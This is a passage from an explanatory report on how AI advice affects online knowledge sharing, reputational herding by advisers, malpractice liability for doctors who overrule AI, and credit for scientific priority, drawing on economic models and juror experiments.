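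These are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the whole site followed the same pattern as Python, advanced questions would have fallen from roughly 17,000 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025. Difficult questions have declined more slowly than easy ones, but most of them are probably no longer being asked on the site either.

None of this shows how much knowledge was lost. The count excludes answers, reading and deleted questions. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis. Reasoning kept there no longer helps strangers unless an AI developer trains on it. Programmers may also use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the results elsewhere.

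### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit shows no comparable decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that answer practical questions with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the practical communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Detection software suggested that AI-written posts could explain only 2 to 3 percentage points of this rise. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* also found no decline in Reddit's developer communities.

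Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posting in different types of community was already diverging at rates as large as the published effects of ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities after the launch, but they had been falling at about 18% a year beforehand. This casts doubt on the exact size of the 25% estimate for Stack Overflow, because comparing Stack Overflow with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes on the site. However, such earlier trends can hardly explain a fall of more than 90% in three years.

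*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared recent, popular articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well with ones that it could not. In an article's first six months, monthly views of the articles it could imitate fell by about 29,000 relative to the others, and monthly edits fell by seven. The result for edits was not significant at the 5% level and was weaker still for older articles. Activity on the articles that ChatGPT could imitate barely changed, and the gap opened because activity on the others grew, which could have causes unrelated to AI. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this study as evidence of less reading and writing, but it supports the claim about reading much better than the claim about writing.

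*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of English Wikipedia and found little evidence that generative AI had changed long-term trends in participation. Editors were already doing less discussion and governance work relative to writing articles, and a shrinking core of editors was doing more of what remained. AI may affect page views more than edits. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight fall in views of some scientific categories during 2024, though whether AI contributed is unsettled. If fewer readers eventually means fewer new editors, AI could still reduce contributions later.

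### Should advice be less precise on purpose?

Since highly accurate advice discourages effort in the model, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to it. The effective precision then satisfies

1/τ_effective = 1/τ_A + variance of the noise.

In the example, noise with a variance of about 1.2 would reduce an AI's precision from 1 to the best long-run level of 0.45. If public knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this two-phase policy gives the best long-run average welfare among policies that eventually settle on a constant level of noise.

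Temporary losses, however long, don't affect a long-run average. Suppose the example community has settled at the best level, where 70% of people get both estimates right. If the regulator lifted the cap, the share would rise to 76% in the next period, return to 70% in the one after, then drop to 65% and keep falling. The cap therefore makes people worse off today to benefit later users. In medicine, that could mean knowingly giving patients worse advice than the technology allows.

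The regulator would also have to know where to set the cap. If the example community had 10,000 members instead of 100,000, the collapse threshold would be about 0.32, so a cap of 0.45 would still allow a collapse. A single cap could be needlessly strict for a large field and too loose for a small one. Where AI contributes enough discoveries of its own, there might be no collapse for the cap to prevent.

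Kallel and El Louadi consider the policy politically infeasible. No developer wants to make its product worse, users could switch to a competitor, and governments would have to agree on how to measure accuracy. They see more hope in rules for particular professions or in warnings like those on medicines. Robbins instead proposes employing experienced practitioners to audit AI output and publish corrections.

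Acemoglu and colleagues and their critics agree that pooling human knowledge better would help. In the model, a larger community that shares its findings always has higher welfare, although the benefit grows slowly. In the example, making the community ten times larger raises the collapse threshold from 0.32 to 0.88. In a further extension where AI can do some of the pooling, public knowledge still vanishes at very high accuracy unless AI improves pooling fast enough.

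Learning also depends on how AI pools knowledge. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one question.

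## Does contradicting the AI damage a career?

Contradicting AI advice can damage a career if the employer expects capable people to agree with the AI and rarely finds out who was right. Openly following the advice can also damage a career, because it may suggest that a person has little judgment of their own. Which risk is greater depends largely on what the employer can see.

### Wrong together and wrong alone

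Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know because they care how the labor market rates them. In reputational herding, unlike in an informational cascade, people copy others because dissent would make them look less able.

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simplified version of the model in which two managers decide in turn whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each manager is either able or weak, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. A weak manager's private signal is right only half the time. An able manager's signal is usually right, and two able managers always receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, because some surprises would mislead any competent person. The market later sees both decisions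 and learns whether the project was good.

Let half of all managers be able, and let their signals be right 80% of the time. If the market believes that both managers followed their own signals, it will put these odds on the second one being able:

| | Second manager was right | Second manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice as the first | 65% | 46% |
| Made the opposite choice | 53% | 13% |

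If two managers disagree, they can't both be able, so the one who turns out to be right gains almost nothing. If they make the same mistake, each loses little, because the same signal might have misled two able people. Now suppose the first manager declines to invest and the second has a favorable signal. The two signals cancel, so the project is again equally likely to be good or bad. Investing would leave the second manager with an average rating of 33%, and copying would bring 56%, so the second manager copies. Once the market realizes that the second manager would copy with either signal, it learns nothing from the copying and leaves the second manager's rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

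Scharfstein and Stein thought this required able managers to have correlated signals. If signals are independent, a manager's rating is 62% after a correct choice and 29% after a wrong one, whatever the other manager did. The second manager above would then be indifferent between investing and copying. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) point out that this tie occurs only if the project is initially as likely to be good as bad. If it has a 60% chance of being good and the first manager invests, an unfavorable signal brings the second manager's estimate back to 60%. Investing then gives an expected rating of 48%, and declining gives 42%. The second manager herds by choosing the more likely outcome, much as in a cascade. Correlated signals strengthen this tendency because they let people share the blame.

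People behave differently when they know how good they are. In the example with correlated signals, a manager whose private information makes them more than 67% sure that they are able can risk dissenting. With independent signals, 55% is enough. But dissent then becomes a sign of confidence, and some less promising managers contradict the first manager just to look promising. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) describes a similar result by Prendergast and Stole (1996), in which managers who want to seem like fast learners rely too heavily on their private information at first and later resist changing their minds.

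### When the AI moves first

An AI recommendation can take the place of the first manager's decision. Suppose an employer thinks an adviser is equally likely to be able or weak, and that able advisers agree with the model 90% of the time and weak ones 60%. The chance that the adviser is able rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% if they agree with the model and falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% if they disagree.

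The employer may later learn whether the adviser or the AI was right. Suppose the AI answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Able advisers catch eight of the 10 errors and wrongly reject two of the 90 correct answers. Weak advisers reject 40% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones.

| | Able adviser, per 100 questions | Weak adviser, per 100 questions | Chance that the adviser is able |
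|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and the model is right | 88 | 54 | 62% |
| Agrees, and the model is wrong | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Dissents, and the model is wrong | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Dissents, and the model is right | 2 | 36 | 5% |

Let s be the probability that the employer learns the outcome, and let w be the adviser's own estimate of the probability that the model is wrong. Dissent gives the better expected reputation when

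s(0.98w − 0.57) > 0.4(1 − s).

An adviser who is certain the model is wrong should speak up only if the employer has at least a 49% chance of finding out who was right. The required chance rises to 65% if the adviser is 80% confident, and to 95% at 60% confidence. Below about 58% confidence, dissent doesn't benefit the adviser even if the employer is certain to find out.

Shared errors make this much worse if they also fool able people. Suppose able advisers still agree with the model 90% of the time but catch only three of its ten errors, while weak advisers reject answers as before. The employer would then see a 43% chance that an adviser who correctly disagreed with the model was able, and a 54% chance for one who was wrong along with it. Disagreeing would never be better for an adviser's reputation than agreeing, even if the adviser was certain the model was wrong and the employer always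 learned the truth. This is the shared-blame effect that Scharfstein and Stein described, with an AI as the first mover. People would then get the least credit for exposing the errors that are hardest to spot.

The calculation assumes that the employer sees only verdicts and outcomes. An adviser who can show a laboratory measurement or the original document doesn't have to wait to be proved right, and doesn't look like someone who rejects answers at random. An independent check therefore helps a career more if it produces evidence that others can inspect. If it convinces only the adviser, and the employer seldom learns outcomes, the adviser has a career reason to keep quiet about an error and so little career reason to look for one.

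If advisers routinely pretended to agree with the AI, an employer who realized this would give their agreement less weight, which could weaken the incentive to pretend. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds that active selection by the person who receives the advice can also undo the incentive to herd.

### When following the AI looks weak

The employer in this example compares final answers and can't tell whether the adviser reached them independently. Software often also records the adviser's first answer and whether it changed after the AI's recommendation appeared. Agreeing with a good model before seeing its answer suggests ability, but switching to its answer afterward may suggest a lack of it.

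Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how people respond to this kind of record by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category for each image, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second session at $20, based partly on ratings from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw only final accuracy for one group, but for the others also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

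| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible appeared more independent but had gathered no better evidence. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate, and they became no better at choosing when to overrule the AI. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the other group's switches in a simulation, accuracy fell by almost as much as it had with visible switching.

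All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling some workers that the specialist had also heard about their strong track records made no difference, and some said it raised expectations that they tried to meet by using the AI less. When workers chose which quality their public feedback should emphasize, 12% of those whose switching was hidden picked confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use.

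Their fear had some basis. Almog later had 93 of the rehired workers rate other workers, with pay that depended on picking accurate ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by about one point, while each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. By their colleagues' standards, then, the workers overreacted. Switching 4.3 percentage points less often would have raised their ratings by about 1.5 points, but the lost accuracy would have lowered them by 2.7. The specialist may have weighed accuracy and switching differently.

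In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants used the AI less even when nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. Minority participants reacted more strongly than white ones, a difference that did not appear on Upwork. Sorting images is a short, fairly humble task, so switching might matter more in work that people associate with intelligence, or less in a long working relationship where a manager already knows someone's ability.

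### Hiding the AI's reasons

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, argue that the damage depends on why a person and an AI disagree. They call it an attention difference when the AI points to something a doctor overlooked, such as a shadow on a scan, and a comprehension difference when both saw the shadow but disagree about what it means. Admitting an oversight does a doctor little harm, but giving way on interpretation amounts to conceding that the AI has better judgment.

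In one career model, able doctors interpret evidence perfectly and weak doctors interpret it less well than the AI. Doctors care only about looking able, and an evaluator sees their first and final decisions. If the AI shows its reasons, an able doctor keeps their own interpretation. A weak doctor would make better decisions by switching to the AI's interpretation, but switching would reveal that they are weak, so they keep their own too.

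If the AI gives only its recommendation, nobody can tell whether a disagreement arose because the doctor missed evidence. Even an able doctor must then consider that possibility, and may do best to follow the AI. Weak doctors can then follow it too without revealing that they are weak. To illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical numbers, suppose 60 of every 100 disagreements come from missed evidence, and the AI is right in 90% of those. In the other 40, suppose the AI is right 10% of the time against an able doctor and 70% of the time against a weak one.

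| Correct decisions per 100 disagreements | Reasons shown | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Able doctor | 90 | 58 |
| Weak doctor | 66 | 82 |

In this example, hiding the AI's reasons improves average accuracy only if fewer than a third of doctors are able. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, hiding the reasons helps when able people are rare enough. They also note that it can do harm when the doctor and the AI agree. Both may see nothing wrong, but the AI may have noticed something whose importance only the doctor would recognize, and the doctor will never hear of it. If someone verifies decisions afterwards, able doctors can prove themselves by keeping to their own judgment when the AI disagrees, and hiding the reasons may no longer help.

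An employer could instead let people consult the AI privately and see only their final decision. Li and colleagues show that this too can improve accuracy, and Almog's hidden-switching group, which did better, worked under a similar arrangement. But an employer who can't see who relied on the AI may treat ten matching answers as independent opinions when all ten came from the AI, and neither study measures this problem.

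Li and colleagues also find that hiding the AI's reasons can lead people to gather more evidence. A doctor who sees an explanation can judge whether the recommendation seems sensible without looking further, so a confirmatory test is more valuable when the explanation is missing. This result is theoretical and concerns cases where the doctor already disagrees with the AI, so hiding the reasons gives no one a reason to check an answer that looks right.

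### Advice that no outcome can test

Advisers can also protect themselves by recommending whatever nobody will evaluate. A failed product launch leaves a record with someone's name on it, but a launch that nobody proposed leaves none. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, model an expert who exploits this. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, give a formula for how sure an adviser has to be before recommending the risky option:

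f/(g + b + f),

where f is the reputation lost if it fails, g is the reputation gained if it succeeds and b is any bonus for success. If success adds 10 points and failure costs 20, the adviser has to be 67% sure. A bonus worth 10 points lowers that to 50%. A star adviser who could gain 5 points and lose 30 would have to be 86% sure. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the required confidence rises with reputation if failure becomes more damaging, relative to the benefit of success, as an adviser's standing improves.

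A success bonus is an expensive remedy because it goes mostly to confident advisers who would have spoken up anyway. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), the cheapest contract instead pays the adviser when a recommended project fails. In the paper's numerical example, the organization wants advisers to recommend any project they think has at least a 51% chance of success, and the recommended projects succeed 63% of the time on average. To make recommending worth $1 more to an adviser who is only 51% sure, the organization must offer a success bonus of $1.97, which it pays 63% of the time, at an average cost of $1.24. A failure payment must be $2.03, but the organization pays it only 37% of the time, at an average cost of $0.75.

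A guarantee of continued employment would work in place of a cash payment, as would a rule that judges a decision by the evidence available at the time. The adviser must still prefer success to failure, and in the model they do because they have a stake in the project's results. Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that removing all the excess caution is never worth the cost. Keeping a reviewer's veto confidential can replace some of the payment, although in their example this holds only if the reviewer catches fewer than about 5% of bad projects.

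Better execution can make advisers even more cautious. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a project succeeds only if the advice was good and the client carried it out well. Suppose a client thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser is able, and favorable assessments are right 90% of the time when they come from able advisers and 60% when they come from weak ones. If poor execution causes half of good projects to fail, a failure lowers the client's estimate to 44%. If execution is flawless, a failure lowers it to 20%, because only bad advice could have caused it. An adviser who worries enough about future income may then stop recommending projects altogether.

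None of these contract models includes an AI, but they suggest that it matters who proposes the change. If the AI recommends keeping the current treatment and a doctor proposes a new one, the outcome will test the doctor's judgment, and protecting the doctor after a failure would encourage justified dissent. If the AI recommends the new treatment and the doctor blocks it, the hospital may never learn who was right. It still sees the disagreement, so the doctor's rating could stay at 20%. The models also take the quality of the adviser's evidence as given. Their contracts encourage people to act on what they already know, and would not by themselves pay for the $50 check.

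### Which way the pressure runs

An adviser may contradict an AI to steer a client, not to build a reputation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), an adviser who can predict the answer a client will get from a chatbot exaggerates in the other direction. If the adviser wants the client to settle on 100, the chatbot's answer is 80, and the client averages that answer with the adviser's, the adviser will say 120. If there is only an even chance that the client consults the chatbot, the adviser will say 104. An employer who took either figure as the adviser's honest estimate would overestimate how far the evidence departs from the AI's answer.

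Employers can observe most of the conditions that decide which career pressure dominates:

| Condition at work | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The employer sees final answers but seldom learns outcomes, and thinks able people mostly agree with the AI | Deference |
| Able people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI | Deference, even if outcomes come to light |
| The AI recommends the cautious option, and only bold proposals get tested | Deference |
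| The employer sees each switch to the AI's answer | Contrarian display |
| The AI shows its reasons, and the dispute is about interpretation | Contrarian display, especially by weaker advisers |
| The employer soon learns most outcomes, or can inspect the evidence behind a dissent | Less of both |

The evidence for the two pressures is uneven. Almog measured contrarian display in a real labor market, though only on one simple task, while the argument for reputational herding towards an AI relies on models of human managers. Professionals may also fear a lawsuit more than a poor rating, and the law can change the consequences of being wrong after going against the AI.

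## Does the law make following the AI the safe choice?

Following the AI is often the safer choice legally, mainly because people who overrule an AI that was right can face extra blame. It is much less certain that people who follow an AI that was wrong are protected. Both the extra blame and any such protection encourage defensive deference, which means following AI advice against one's own judgment to avoid blame or legal liability. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit as well as damage a career.

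### How courts decide what counts as negligent

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, so a bad outcome does not prove negligence.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how new technology raises the legal standard of care. In 1932 a US appeals court ruled that a tugboat was negligently equipped because it lacked a working radio, which would have picked up storm warnings, even though tugs did not generally carry one. Under a test from a later case, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Courts long exempted doctors from this test and let them defend themselves by showing that they had done what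 other doctors customarily did, but by 2009 almost half of US states were instead asking what a reasonable doctor would do.

By this test, a doctor who skips the $50 check from the earlier example isn't negligent if the check would prevent an expected loss of only $10, but could be liable if it would prevent one of $100. The law can therefore give doctors a reason to check even when the loss would fall entirely on the patient. But the test counts only the harm to that patient, not the value of a published correction to the other 9,999 users.

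### From better diagnosis to missing data

Froomkin and colleagues argue that liability could eventually remove the people and the evidence needed to test an AI. Their argument assumes that AI will make demonstrably fewer errors than doctors in some areas of diagnosis. It already does on test cases. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that. But Berz argues that hospitals are harder than test cases, and cites research in which widely used models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. An AI that beats the average doctor may also do worse than a particular specialist, or fail a group of patients who were rare in its training data.

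Once an AI is better than doctors, Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to make using it part of the standard of care, much as they came to require X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. A doctor who then overrules the AI and is wrong seriously risks losing a lawsuit. One objection is that the law protects doctors who follow standard care, whatever the AI recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports the argument that AI is therefore safest as "a confirmatory tool", which gives doctors a reason to ignore it whenever it disagrees with standard care. This objection no longer applies if following the AI becomes standard care.

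Courts can also favor a technology for too long. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labor and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but malpractice verdicts continued, and US hospitals still used the monitors in about 85% of births. A legal standard could protect a shared error in the same way, even after someone publishes evidence against it.

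Froomkin and colleagues then argue that a hospital that buys an AI saves money only if it employs fewer diagnosticians, because otherwise it pays for both. In their account, the remaining doctors have to review more cases, and do so less carefully, while carrying the same liability. Students then start to avoid the specialty. Froomkin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted to stop training radiologists. But radiologists do more than read images, and Froomkin and colleagues themselves note that in 2017–18 diagnostic radiology attracted its highest share of US residency applicants since 2010. In studies from 2026, radiologists still read scans alongside AI.

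When doctors make fewer independent diagnoses, the data needed to correct the AI become scarce. If an AI always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, nobody finds out whether radiation would have worked better. New scanners also require new training images, which experts have to label. Liability could reduce this evidence further. Suppose an AI misreads 200 of 10,000 scans, and doctors would catch half of those errors if they felt free to disagree. They would make 100 corrections, but only ten if fear of a lawsuit made them overrule the AI in just a tenth of the cases where they caught an error.

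However, some errors are discovered even when nobody dissents. A surgeon who operates and finds no tumor has discovered a false alarm, although a missed tumor may go unnoticed for years. AI companies could also hire doctors to label new data. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that companies would keep enough good doctors on staff between generations of equipment, since an average MRI scanner stays in use for more than 11 years. They argue that nobody could be confident the AI would keep improving, though they don't claim it must get worse.

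### What mock jurors decided

In an experiment, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 652 potential jurors to consider a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 to consider one who missed a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

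| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The no-AI version makes it possible to separate any penalty for overriding correct AI advice from any protection for following wrong advice. Compared with that version, missing what the AI had found raised the share of jurors against the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points in the brain bleed case (a statistically significant difference) and by 13.5 points in the cancer case. Missing the abnormality along with the AI lowered the share by only 6.3 points in the brain bleed case and 1.7 points in the cancer case, and AuntMinnie reports that agreeing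 with the AI did not help the defense in either case. When jurors know nothing about the AI's accuracy, then, the data support the penalty but not the protection.

Telling participants the AI's error rates changed this. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the penalty in the brain bleed case disappeared. When they learned that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong, the share who sided against a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI fell to 34%, 22 points lower than in the version without AI. With roughly 130 participants per version, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, though it could explain the nine-point gap in the cancer case. So agreeing with an AI that jurors know to be reliable may protect people after all. If so, the errors that even a very good AI makes would be the easiest to excuse, and every doctor who shared them could use the same defense.

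In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" until they hear that it makes mistakes. The study's participants read short summaries, without the expert witnesses and jury discussion of a real trial. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, although what lawyers expect a jury to decide can influence the settlement.

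### How strong is the pressure?

A doctor who overrules the AI correctly prevents the injury, and with it the lawsuit. The figures from the brain bleed case give a rough idea of how sure the doctor needs to be. Suppose that following wrong advice and overruling correct advice would harm the patient equally, and that every injury leads to a trial. If w is the doctor's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, overruling it carries less legal risk when

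0.729(1 − w) < 0.5w,

which means that w must be above 59%. If the law were neutral, 50% would be enough. Using the figures for jurors who know the error rates (48.8% and 34%) reduces the risk on both sides but leaves the threshold at 59%. This pressure is real but moderate, and a doctor who is almost certain that the AI is wrong still has a legal reason to say so.

Froomkin and colleagues note that in radiology, missed abnormalities are the errors most likely to lead to malpractice claims. Ordering another test is the safe response both when the radiologist doubts an alarm from the AI and when the radiologist suspects something the AI hasn't flagged. The law therefore seems to favor acting on any alarm, whether it comes from the AI or the radiologist, more than it favors following the AI.

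In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, says that this caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up. But the extra tests also produce independent evidence. A negative result after an alarm shows that the AI may have been wrong. An all-clear from the AI doesn't prompt a test in the same way, so defensive medicine is likely to reveal more of an AI's false alarms than of its misses.

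Radiologists differ in how much they worry about overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and only four said they looked less carefully at scans it had cleared. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) found that some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service were at first wary of overriding a chest X-ray tool but soon became comfortable doing so.

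### Reading the scan before the AI does

The same research group then tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. The experiment appears in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). All 282 participants read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI correctly flagged but the radiologist missed. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

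In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who did so in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so the first reading may remove the whole penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether participants were responding to the second look itself or to the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

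Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer is an independent check, and here it would benefit the radiologist personally. But the jurors rewarded the effort rather than the result, since the radiologist was equally wrong in both versions. A record of the first reading could also hurt a radiologist who noticed a bleed and then accepted the AI's all-clear, because it would show that the first reading was right. That risk might encourage people to stand by their first answers, as some of the freelancers did when employers could see them switching to the AI's answer.

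### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a physician whose decision harmed a patient. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, accepting a recommendation for standard care reduced the risk of liability compared with rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation for nonstandard care and providing standard care instead brought no similar protection.

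A doctor who gives the usual treatment against an AI's advice therefore can't count on the defense that standard care normally provides. But every story included an AI, so the experiment can't show whether accepting its advice shielded doctors or rejecting it added to the blame. When doctors departed from standard care on the AI's recommendation, participants may have objected to the departure itself. Stremitzer, quoted in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, still advises doctors not to follow an AI they strongly believe is wrong, because rejecting its advice could prevent harm.

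Many countries don't use juries in such cases. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ask whether the American pattern also holds where court-appointed experts determine liability. Experts may know more about an AI's limits than jurors do, but they may also be more likely to see its use as normal practice.

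### Is there a duty to follow a better AI?

In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that under this rule doctors have no general duty to follow an AI merely because it is more accurate on average. They would have a duty to use an AI only if regulators had approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) had endorsed it, and adequate information about its training data and limits were available. They would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they could also understand, in clinical terms, why the AI made it.

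Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice by giving a good reason, such as evidence that the patient differs from those the AI was designed for, but unease would not be enough. This could discourage doctors from acting on a hunch, but it also gives them a reason to order a test to check it. Berz adds that blindly following an AI against other clinical signs may itself be negligent. The analysis covers diagnostic tools but not generative AI such as chatbots.

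Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues less than it may seem. Berz expects following AI tools to become part of ordinary competence if official bodies endorse more of them and doctors come to rely on them. Endorsement would filter out some bad tools but also steer many doctors toward the same tool.

Recent legislation has not settled how courts should treat a doctor who disagrees with an AI. Another article in AJMC (2026) notes that Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, which keeps a human in charge in that field. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but its AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

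There is also little case law, according to Lauren DeMoss, a healthcare lawyer quoted in Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's health guidance contributed to a near-fatal emergency. The suit is against the developer, so it may clarify who is liable for bad advice without deciding when a doctor should reject it.

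In aviation, a pilot can get into legal trouble for taking over from the autopilot or for failing to pay attention while it is on. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 1983 legal article for the claim that a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. They also cite a 1949 US ruling that people in charge of a plane on autopilot must still keep a proper lookout. The parallel with a diagnostic AI is loose, because an autopilot flies the plane and doesn't just give advice.

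### Protecting a documented dissent

Froomkin and colleagues compare two ways to make it safer for doctors to disagree with an AI. A safe harbor would protect doctors who overrule the AI unless they are grossly negligent, but leave them liable for not consulting it or for not overruling it when they should. The second option would define the standard of care as an AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. Doctors would then have to justify overruling the AI in the ordinary way, but a patient could not win a lawsuit simply by showing that the doctor had overruled it.

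Froomkin and colleagues prefer the second rule because a safe harbor could encourage too many overrides. In the earlier example, users rejected 715 correct answers along with 40 wrong ones. Corrections also help train the AI only when the doctor is right, and a very accurate AI makes few errors to correct. But requiring both a doctor and an AI is expensive and could make care unaffordable for some patients.

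A narrower safe harbor could cover only doctors who recorded their evidence and reasons before anyone knew the outcome. That would help a doctor with a test result more than one with a hunch. Berz already wants doctors to record why they accepted, modified or set aside an AI's output. English courts can draw conclusions from missing records. In one case, the court viewed a worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments.

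Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout* (2026). If the file contains the AI's findings but not the doctor's reasons, a jury will see only that the doctor ignored a warning. The juror experiments tested a second reading and the disclosure of error rates but not written reasons, so we don't know how much a note from the doctor would help.

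## Does credit for being first keep scientists on neglected approaches?

Credit for being first can keep some scientists on a neglected approach, because they face fewer rivals there. It works poorly when everyone underrates the approach, and it gives scientists little reason to repeat published work. A scientist who correctly overrules an AI may have made a discovery, whereas a doctor who does so gains nothing extra. The priority rule is the scientific custom of giving nearly all credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and scientists have to publish to get that credit. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) describes how this helps with the public-goods problem. Researchers can't sell a finding once they have published it, but they gain prestige instead.

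### A hundred chemists and two methods

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, yet a few geologists kept working on continental drift. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that science was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time made drift less likely to be right.

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. If n chemists use a method, it succeeds with probability

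p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. The first few people add the most. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 60% for method A and 30% for method B. If each chemist simply picks the more promising method, all 100 choose A. The number on A that gives the best chance of discovery is

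(100k + ln p_A − ln p_B)/(2k) ≈ 57.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 100 use A, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to B has a 1.5% chance. That chemist still thinks A is twice as promising, but nobody else is competing for the prize if B works. Others follow until 28 chemists use B. Everyone then has about a 0.8% chance, and nobody would gain by switching.

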